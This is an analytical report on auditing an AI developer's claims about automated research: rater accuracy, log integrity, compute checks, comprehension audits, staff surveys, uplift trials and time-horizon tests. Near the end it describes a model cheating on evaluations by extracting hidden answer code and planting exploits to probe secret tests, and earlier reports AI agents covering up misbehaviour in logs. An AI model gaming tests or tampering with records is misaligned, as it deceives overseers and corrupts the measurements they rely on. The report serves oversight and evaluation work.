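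The model and the researchers agree on 266 of the 300 tasks, or 89%. Because most tasks are below AL4, two raters who assigned levels at random in these proportions would agree 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. Here it is (0.887 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638), or about 0.69, which is good agreement by common rules of thumb. The headline figure is still almost five percentage points too high, because the model wrongly rated 24 tasks as AL4 or above and missed only 10 that belonged there. A developer that validates its rater should therefore publish the whole table comparing the model's ratings with the researchers'.

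Raw agreement would be nearly useless for a month like February. If only 1% of tasks are at AL4, a rater that never awards AL4 agrees with the researchers 99% of the time.

The researchers can be wrong too. If they disagree with each other on one task in five, the definition of AL4 is too vague for any rater to apply well. Much of the disagreement will probably be about how closely a person directed the agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes measures of human attention that would help raters judge this. From transcripts, a company could measure how concrete people's instructions were, how often they questioned or redirected the agent, and how long they spent inspecting its output. No leading developer publishes such measures.

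Two further tests show whether the rating model relies on the wrong evidence. The evaluator can delete the agents' progress reports from the records and run the ratings again. If the share at AL4 drops sharply, the model has been relying on the agents' claims about who did the work. The evaluator can also swap the names in a sample of conversations, so that the researcher's messages appear to come from the agent and vice versa. A careful rater should then change its rating.

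### Changing the rater can create a trend

Developers replace their models every few months, and they will be tempted to use the newest one as the rater. Suppose Claude leads 15% of a team's work in both February and August. In February the developer uses an older model that catches 60% of AL4 tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it reports 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 10%. In August it uses a newer model that catches 95% and wrongly flags 12%, so it reports 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.12, or about 24%. The index more than doubles even though Claude's share of the work is the same.

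A change of rater could hardly explain the whole rise Anthropic reported. The February rater would have had to miss more than 93% of the AL4 work to report under 1% when the true share was 15%. But a change of rater could easily distort smaller movements, such as a rise from 26% to 30% between two quarters, which readers might take as acceleration.

The evaluator can prevent this by having one fixed model, with fixed instructions, rate every month's records. When the company retires that model, the old and new raters should both rate the same few months of records, so that readers can see how much of the change in ratings comes from the switch. Even a fixed model may become less accurate as the work changes. A rater from early 2026 may misread the records of agents that work in large groups or write in a compressed style. Researchers should therefore re-rate a fresh sample of tasks, perhaps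 only 100, each time the company publishes.

### Altered logs, unlogged tools and unusual weeks

Agents, as well as dishonest managers, may tamper with a log. METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator should check whether agents or research staff have permission to edit or delete entries, and whether the company copies logs as they arrive to a store that neither can change. She can also plot log entries per hour against chip use and ask the company to explain any mismatch, such as six hours with few or no entries while the chips stay busy.

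The figures also miss work that moves to a tool nobody logs. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents covers only its most-used platform, so a team that switched to another would drop out of the count. Bodkin and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for AI use in public code. They searched for signatures that coding agents add to their changes, accounts of known agents, and names that some tools give to their working copies of the code. But the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex agent leaves no such signature by default, and "squashing" a series of changes into one before merging it can erase signatures. The researchers therefore treat their finding that AI had a part in 17% of changes in the second quarter of 2026 as a minimum.

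An evaluator inside a company can check the transcripts better by comparing them with network records or the bills for AI use. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a secret project could escape an audit of the development process, but argue that a large project would be hard to hide because advanced AI research needs so much compute.

A short sampling period can mislead even if every record in it is accurate. Anthropic's figures on safety work, about 6% of all R&D compute and 12% of the AI-driven part, come from one week, 13 to 20 July. Suppose the company used 100 units of R&D compute that week, 6 for safety and 40 for a large training run. If the run ended the next Monday and nothing else changed, safety's share would rise to 10%. A company that chose the week after looking at the data could pick almost any figure within that range. The scheduler holds data for every week, so the evaluator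 can ask for the whole quarter or choose the weeks herself.

Someone also has to decide which jobs count as safety work. A job that trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully could count as safety or as product development. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and says that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on compute.

To check the classification, the evaluator should sample chip-hours instead of jobs, because a few very large jobs probably use most of the compute. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample dollars instead of invoices. Suppose a week's jobs used a million chip-hours, and the evaluator selects every 10,000th chip-hour and checks the job it belongs to. She will check at most 100 jobs, including every job that used 10,000 chip-hours or more.

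The two July percentages also limit how much compute AI-driven work could have used. Safety took 12% of the compute used by AI-driven work and 6% of all R&D compute. The first amount can't exceed the second, so AI-driven work used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. If the scheduler's logs showed a share of 70%, one of the definitions would have to differ from what the published text suggests.

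### Confirmation from outside the company

All of these tests use records that the developer controls. Wirecard's auditors made the mistake of accepting documents from the company instead of writing to the bank. To check compute, the evaluator can ask the cloud provider directly for the total chip-hours on all of the developer's accounts in August and compare that figure with the scheduler's total.

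The provider's total won't match the research total in the developer's logs, because the developer also pays for chips that sit idle and uses others to serve customers. If the provider reports 100 million chip-hours, and the logs show 60 million for research and 28 million for customers, the evaluator has 12 million to explain. The provider may be able to tell from power use whether those chips were running. If they were, the evaluator has found either a gap in the logs or an undisclosed project.

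Computing providers are not fully independent of developers, however. Amazon and Google both rent computing capacity to Anthropic and have invested in it. A developer that runs its own data centres has no provider to ask, although its electricity supplier could confirm roughly how much power they used.

Outside records are of little use for checking the 26% figure itself, because a code-hosting site's records can show when a change arrived and from which account, but not who thought of it.

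### Comprehension audits

Work at AL4 has a human supervisor by definition, but supervision is hard to verify from records. A code change's approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer spent two seconds or two hours on it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Epoch AI's definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand the result. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it.

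The auditor chooses a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, at random or because something looks worrying. She studies the code, results and documents before telling the team. She then calls the people responsible to a meeting of about ninety minutes, with too little notice for them to learn what they should already know. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.

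At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole field understands this poorly. If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything.

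Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, which they drafted with an AI model. A team has built software, most of it written by agents, that ranks training runs and passes the best model to other teams. The team leader says the software leaves out runs that stopped early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit, even though a colleague had reviewed every code change.

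The researchers cite code reviews in 2,135 public repositories, belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, as evidence that human attention is thinning. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. The share of changes without traces of AI that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. But reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024, and by June 2026 that rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without traces of AI, and to 36% for changes with them.

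The contrast was sharpest for 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 changes in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by 2026. The researchers did not check whether AI wrote the changes. In repositories that were active throughout, the review rate fell less, to about 40%.

These data are weak evidence about understanding. Comments per line fall automatically when changes get longer, and the line count includes tool-generated files that nobody would read. Human reviewers may also now let AI reviewers make routine remarks. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower than for the rest, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted repositories by their number of contributors. Work inside the leading companies also differs from open-source work and may well be more automated.

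Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if teams could not explain 10% of contributions. They estimate that it would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, and take up about 150 hours of the developer's staff time. Even if all 22 teams passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. The researchers concede that if a pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether staff understood their work or the audit was a poor test. They have no practical experience with the method yet.

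An evaluator of the automation index could try the method on a small scale by drawing her 22 contributions from the tasks that Anthropic counted as AL4. If the staff who approved the contributions couldn't explain several of them, she would have reason to doubt that a human meaningfully supervised that work. Part of the 26% would then belong with the unsupervised work that fits neither AL4 nor AL5.

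## Surveys and interviews with the developer's staff

Logs and code records show what an agent did, but not how long the same work would have taken without it or whether its ideas were any good. Staff who work with the models all day have some sense of both, so an evaluator has reason to ask them.

Developers also survey and interview their own staff, partly because their tests have become too easy. SmarterX reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, scored 427x on a kernel optimization test, where Anthropic treats 300x as equal to 40 hours of human work. When a model passes almost every test, the scores no longer show how close it is to doing a researcher's job. METR points out that surveys can also cover qualitative questions that other methods can't.

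Staff often give wrong answers even when they are honest. A researcher who says AI makes her four times as productive has to guess how much she would have done without it. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Employees also usually know why the company is asking, and those who hold its shares have a financial interest in how it looks.

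### The 16 answers behind Anthropic's February report

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field as very low. The company argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher (an "L4" at Anthropic), and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. As METR explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

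The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic then messaged those five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

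One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

An employee who saw a 45% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher would have chosen the same survey option as one who saw a 0.1% chance. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been just as reassuring. METR rated this weakness in the question a significant issue, meaning that it made the claim meaningfully uncertain but did not overturn the report's main conclusion.

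The follow-up could also have biased the result. Suppose three of the five who gave alarming answers had misread the question, and three of the other eleven would have given alarming answers if they hadn't misread it. Correcting only the first three would reduce the number of alarming answers from five to two, while correcting everyone would leave it at five. Staff may also find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the messages, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and classed the follow-up as a minor issue. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers when it released the model.

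The survey's wording pointed towards a particular answer. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy that requires stronger safeguards. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that level. In the table with the key question, it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could plausibly lead staff to understate what the model could do.

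METR also classed the small number of respondents as a minor issue, but that number limits what anyone can infer about the rest of the staff. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random, five initial dissenters would be consistent with 11% to 59% of all its researchers sharing their view (95% confidence interval).

The same 16 people also estimated their productivity gains. SmarterX reports gains from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with an average of 152% (about 2.5x). Differences in their work and in how they understood the question probably each explain some of this sixfold spread.

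### METR's verdict and what changed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research during months of public use.

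This reasoning would not work for a model that the company uses only internally. No outside users would have tried it, and no outside tests would exist unless the developer gave evaluators access. The argument would then depend much more on a staff survey, and the survey's flaws would matter more.

METR finished two versions of the review on 27 April. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other anticipated two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. One correction would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the key question. The other would add the word "modest", which the survey had used, to the report's description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report describe the survey accurately without improving the survey itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but let both versions appear without redactions.

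METR recommended that Anthropic word future surveys neutrally, include more respondents, report how long each had used the model, and either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let respondents choose any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Mythos Preview, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's documentation. One of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The staff said its main weaknesses were managing ambiguous tasks by itself, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking its own work. These remarks are more useful to an evaluator than the 1-in-18 count, because an evaluator can look for the same weaknesses in the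 transcripts.

### Why 12x for staff is not 12x for the company

The gains that Anthropic's staff report have risen quickly:

| Model | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | About 2.5x (mean) |
| Mythos Preview | 130 staff, March 2026 | 4x (median) |
| Mythos 5 | Staff, a few months before the autumn polls | About 6x (average) |
| Most capable internal model | Staff in informal Slack polls, autumn 2026 | About 12x (average) |

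The last two figures come from The Indian Express (2026), which reports that the 12x was double the gain staff had claimed with Mythos 5. The table mixes means and medians, which can differ widely. If nine people report 2x and one reports 100x, the mean is about 12x and the median is 2x. According to Infobae, METR considered the autumn polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as acceleration of the whole company.

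One reason for the difference is that AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of someone who uses AI to build a website in four hours that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. If the other 36 hours of her week go no faster, she has done 36 + 120 = 156 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, a speed-up of 3.9x. But without AI she would have skipped the website and spent all 40 hours on her research, which now gets 10% less of her time. Her real gain is the value of the website minus the value of four hours of research, which may be close to nothing.

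In its early-2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. It then examined the seven who had claimed a gain in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. Seven people is a small sample, and they may not resemble Anthropic's researchers, but their cases suggest that an evaluator should inspect the work of anyone who reports a very large multiple.

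Respondents may also mean different things by the same number. Redwood Research suggests that one straightforward reading of Anthropic's 4x is that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, including time spent in meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood's author considered a 4x in this sense very unlikely. Many of the 130 respondents might have given a lower number if the poll had used this definition.

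Even accurate answers to a well-defined question would not measure the company's overall acceleration. Under the rough rule that Kwa used to combine labour with compute, a true 12x gain for all research staff with no extra compute would speed up research by 12^0.55, or about 3.9x. That is about twice METR's November estimate of 1.9x, which measures growth in benchmark scores. Individual multiples can also understate the company's acceleration, because they can miss research that agents do independently of any particular employee and gains from reorganising the company around AI.

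### A survey that an evaluator could run

An evaluator can avoid most of the problems in Anthropic's survey by running her own. She could proceed as follows:

1. Get the list of research and engineering staff from personnel records, check it against payroll, and draw a random sample from every team, including people who rarely use AI.
2. Give the survey a neutral title, such as "Use of AI tools", and leave out which answer the company expects and which safeguards depend on it.
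3. Ask for probabilities as any number from 0% to 100%, and for gains as multiples with a stated definition.
4. Collect the answers herself under code numbers, and give the company only totals for groups of at least ten people.
5. If answers need clarifying, contact a random selection of all respondents, keep managers out of it, and publish the first answers next to the revised ones.
6. Repeat the same questions every quarter, with some of the same people and some new ones.
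7. Include a few questions whose answers she can look up.

Non-response can bias any survey. When METR emailed strangers for its own survey, only about 2% responded, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. An evaluator inside a company should get a far higher response rate, but she still has to show how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 240 of the 400 people she invites respond, and 72 of them (30%) think that a model could replace an entry-level colleague. The share among all 400 could then be anywhere from 18%, if none of the non-respondents agree, to 58%, if they all do. Another round of reminders would probably improve the result more than extra questions would.

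To measure gains, the evaluator could borrow METR's three questions about value. METR asked respondents how many months they would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire instead, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Somebody who answers "three months" to the first question should answer "about a third" to the last. METR's respondents gave noticeably different answers to these two questions, although their responses were broadly consistent overall. METR dropped 10 of its 359 initial respondents, mostly for contradictory or impossible answers. Many participants complained that the survey was too long, so the evaluator should keep hers to about ten minutes. Surveying 400 people each quarter would then take about 67 hours of staff time per quarter.

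Questions with known answers show how well staff estimate facts about their own work. For example, a verifier could ask staff what share of the code changes they submitted last month was drafted by an agent, and compare the answers with a sample of transcripts. If the staff who answered accurately report a 3x gain from AI and the rest report 10x, the verifier has some reason to put more weight on the 3x. Staff who pass this test could still be wrong about their gains, because remembering last month is easier than estimating what they would have done without AI.

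The median respondent in METR's survey estimated a 2x gain in value in March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR wants to ask the same people again, which would show whether they report the gain they predicted. The evaluator could also ask a developer's staff each quarter how likely the next model is to pass a particular test, and score those forecasts once the model exists.

METR recommends asking managers and staff who study productivity, rather than relying mainly on individual researchers, because their jobs are closer to assessing whether AI tools are worth what the company spends on them. But managers also tend to have more to gain from a flattering figure, especially shortly before a company sells shares, so the evaluator should survey both groups and publish their answers separately.

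The developer will probably object that staff might reveal secrets in their answers. Numerical answers carry little risk, and the evaluator can read free-text answers on the company's own systems. Anonymity is harder to protect, because in a survey of 16 people, colleagues could easily guess who gave the unusual answers. This is another reason to draw a large sample.

### Interviews

Interviews can reveal why one team reports twice the gain of another in a survey. According to METR's summary of its autumn assessment, which Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. Staff described dramatic gains in surveys and in METR's roughly 15 interviews. METR found these accounts hard to interpret but judged them consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is fairly weak support for a doubling,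 since staff could be equally enthusiastic if progress had sped up by 1.5x or 3x.

Two Anthropic employees gave METR much of the help it received. They collected data, did analysis, commented on METR's work and met its researchers often. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. An outsider could hardly understand the records without such people, but an evaluator who depends on two of them will tend to see the evidence they think matters. The Indian Express reports that METR described its own pipeline of information as "relatively narrow".

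The evaluator can interview a wider range of staff by choosing most of the names herself. She could pick some at random from the staff list, some from the records of tasks the company rated as AI-led, and some whose survey answers were far from their team's average, if those people agree to talk to her. She can also accept the company's suggestions, but should state how many interviewees came that way. If one employee in ten knows about a problem, 15 random interviews have a 21% chance of including no one who knows, and 30 have a 4% chance.

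She will learn more by asking about a recent piece of work than by asking how much AI helps in general. With the transcript of an experiment in front of them both, she can ask the researcher:

- who had the idea for the experiment, and what the agent proposed that the team rejected;
- what the researcher checked before accepting the result, and how long that took;
- what the team would have done that week without agents;
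- what the finished experiment changed.

An interviewer can put the same questions separately to two people who worked on an experiment and see where their accounts differ. She can also check some answers against records. For instance, if a researcher says that an agent ran a study for a week without help, the compute scheduler should show the jobs, and the transcript should show few or no human messages.

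Managers should not sit in on the interviews. If a company lawyer attends, the evaluator should say so in her report. She keeps the notes and sends each interviewee a summary to correct, while the company reviews only the text that she intends to publish.

The verifier should record every topic the developer bars staff from discussing and state which of her conclusions it could change. For example, if staff may not discuss how the company improved its training methods, she should say so beside any estimate of how much of the faster progress came from AI.

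The evaluator should also interview the same people more than once. METR changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator who had interviewed everyone only once, in the first two weeks, might well have published a view that METR later dropped.

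## Experiments, output counts and outside tests of autonomy

Staff who report a gain from AI are comparing their work with an estimate of how it would have gone without AI. An experiment can measure both. If a coin flip decides which tasks people do with AI, the tasks done with and without it will be about equally hard on average. A difference in completion time that is too large to be chance then has to come from the AI. This makes a randomised trial the strongest check on uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that studies of this kind increasingly inform decisions about governing and deploying the most advanced models.

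### METR's trial in 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each.

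Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

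The developers had to list their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, because AI can inflate output without speeding up the work. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work, so a trial that counted lines would have found a large gain.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists predicted a 39% cut, and outside machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

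The forecasts also helped correct for chance differences between the groups of tasks assigned by the coin flips. On raw averages, AI tasks took 34% longer, but by the programmers' forecasts those tasks were slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable, with the programmers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Researchers at an AI developer also know their own code well, though they now work with far better models.

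### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories for $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the raw results in February along with an explanation of why it did not trust them. Converted into uplift, the results of both trials are:

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
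|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that some posts still presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

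The trial went wrong because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thinks the lower pay also put people off.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 12.4 hours with it, an uplift of 1.6x. If she withholds those four from the trial, it measures an uplift of only 1.1x.

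Most of the trial's other problems probably also made AI look less useful than it was. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long the first task took. Some did not finish all the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the true gain and "only very weak evidence" for the size of that gain.

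An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, and about 20% overall under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups. Reweighting can't recover much about tasks that nobody submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but calls the trial method "now unreliable". The data give good reason to think that the 2025 slowdown is over, but they can't show whether a company's claim of 2x or 4x is right.

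### Trials that could work inside a developer

METR has proposed several other designs. One is a short, intensive and better-paid experiment, for which participants may accept working without AI. Another gives everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops participants from withholding any but makes the tasks less realistic. A third randomises people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, but this makes refusals to take part a bigger problem and the estimate less precise.

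An AI developer can avoid some of these difficulties because it assigns its staff both their work and their tools. It also doesn't have to take AI away from anyone. When it has a new internal model, it can stagger access:

1. The evaluator lists the measures of success in advance, such as hours spent on tasks already in each team's plan and the quality of the results as rated by colleagues who don't know which model helped.
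2. She draws lots to divide 40 research teams into four groups. The first gets the new model immediately and the others after two, four and six weeks.
3. In each week, she compares the teams that have the model with those still waiting. A holiday or a big launch affects both and so largely cancels out.

This measures the uplift of the new model over the old one. She could estimate the total gain from AI by multiplying the results of successive trials, so that gains of 1.3x, 1.2x and 1.4x make about 2.2x. If each estimate were 10% too high, the product would be a third too high. The comparison can also miss part of the gain, because a team with the new model may improve software that the waiting teams also use. Putting teams that share a lot of code in the same group would reduce this problem.

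For routine work, the company's software could send a random tenth of agent jobs to the previous model without telling staff which ones. The evaluator would compare the two models on how often people had to step in and how much of the code survived review. Nobody could withhold tasks from the comparison, although experienced staff might recognise the older model from its mistakes.

Randomly varying how much compute projects get would test a different assumption. To convert uplift into company-wide speed-up, Kwa assumes that research speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.45, so 50% more compute with the same staff should make research about 20% faster. The evaluator could randomly choose which projects get the extra compute and check whether they progress that much faster. Projects differ so much in size and difficulty that she would need many of them.

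She would also need many tasks to measure uplift precisely. METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. If her tasks varied as much as METR's, she would need about 3,400, nearly 14 times as many, to narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side of the estimate. A company with 500 engineers who each finish two such tasks a week could supply them in under four weeks.

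*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that developers report controlled comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on matched research tasks. The AI-alone condition would also test autonomy.

A developer will object that delaying its best model slows its research. In the example with 40 teams, the average wait is three weeks. If the new model makes teams 1.3 times as fast, the average team loses about three and a half days of work. In return, the developer would find serious faults in the model while only ten teams were using it.

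### From lines of code to uplift

Without such trials, outsiders have tried to infer uplift from staff output. The most detailed attempt is Kwa's note of July 2026. His Cobb-Douglas formula converts Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor into an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that the amount of other work stays the same.

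The formula also makes an assumption about how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning. Kwa tried a more general formula, called CES, in which a parameter σ sets how easily one substitutes for the other. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more planning, so researchers move their time from coding to planning. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time on code. The table gives his results for three values of σ, and its last column applies the same formulas to a fourfold rise.

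| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding (8x code) | Share of time now spent coding (8x code) | Uplift if code rose 8x | Uplift if code rose 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.1x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 1.9x |

Uplift barely depends on σ, partly because of a mathematical coincidence at values close to 8x. An evaluator could estimate σ by asking staff how much of their week they now spend coding, but would learn more from β, the share of the week they spent coding before AI.

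In another version of the model, AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than the code that matters most, which lowers the range to between 2.33x and 2.66x. All these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise to 3.2x.

The quality of the new code affects the uplift estimate far more than the choice of formula does. If half of the code merged today is padding, real output has risen 4x and uplift is the square root of 4, or 2x. If half of just the added code is padding, real output has risen 4.5x and uplift is 2.1x.

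Kwa took a padding factor from METR's first trial, in which ten programmers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Combining it with the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. He doubts that padding explains much more than a factor of two, because code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. But he concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

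Kwa also worries about code that works but hardly anyone needs. Staff at METR, for instance, have used agents to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, which they would never have done by hand. Researchers may also spend more time on code because working with agents is fun. His central estimate after weighing all this is about 2.5x.

His METR colleague Nate Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks that Kwa reads too much into one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5x. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

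Evidence from other software supports Rush's caution. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on an MIT and Wharton School study of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741%, slightly more than Anthropic's eightfold increase, but software releases rose by only 20%. Applying Kwa's formula to the lines alone would have given 2.9x.

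UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes results from Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed data from more than 700 companies. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but staff did not complete significantly more tasks or product features. The time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%.

Releases are a poor measure of AI research because a useful experiment may never ship, and Anthropic's staff have better models than most of these programmers do. Still, the two studies show that Kwa's formula can be badly wrong if review slows the work. The formula assumes that the amount of non-coding work stays constant, which is false if people have to spend more of their time reading code and so less on research.

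An evaluator with access to the code could test directly for padding. She could draw 200 changes from 2023 and 200 from 2026, hide the dates, and ask experienced engineers how many lines each change needed. She could also check whether anyone had used or modified the code since. If the 2026 changes needed 40% of their lines and the 2023 changes needed 80%, the eightfold rise would shrink to fourfold.

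Counts of agents' working time need even more caution. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. That figure measures effort, so it would rise even if most of the agents' work were discarded.

### Time horizons

An evaluator can test how far a model can work without help by giving it tasks. METR gives models a large set of software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half.

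The measure works only if the set includes tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its 12-hour horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He adds that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness when METR tested it in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a secret set of tests would check. The estimate of its horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

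| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

For example, if ten attempts at a long task produced three honest successes, three failures and four cheats, the success rate would be 30% if cheats counted as failures, 50% if they were discarded and 70% if they counted as successes. Discarding cheats also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide.

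Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the model's work. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that found a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could close the loopholes, reword the tasks and rerun them.

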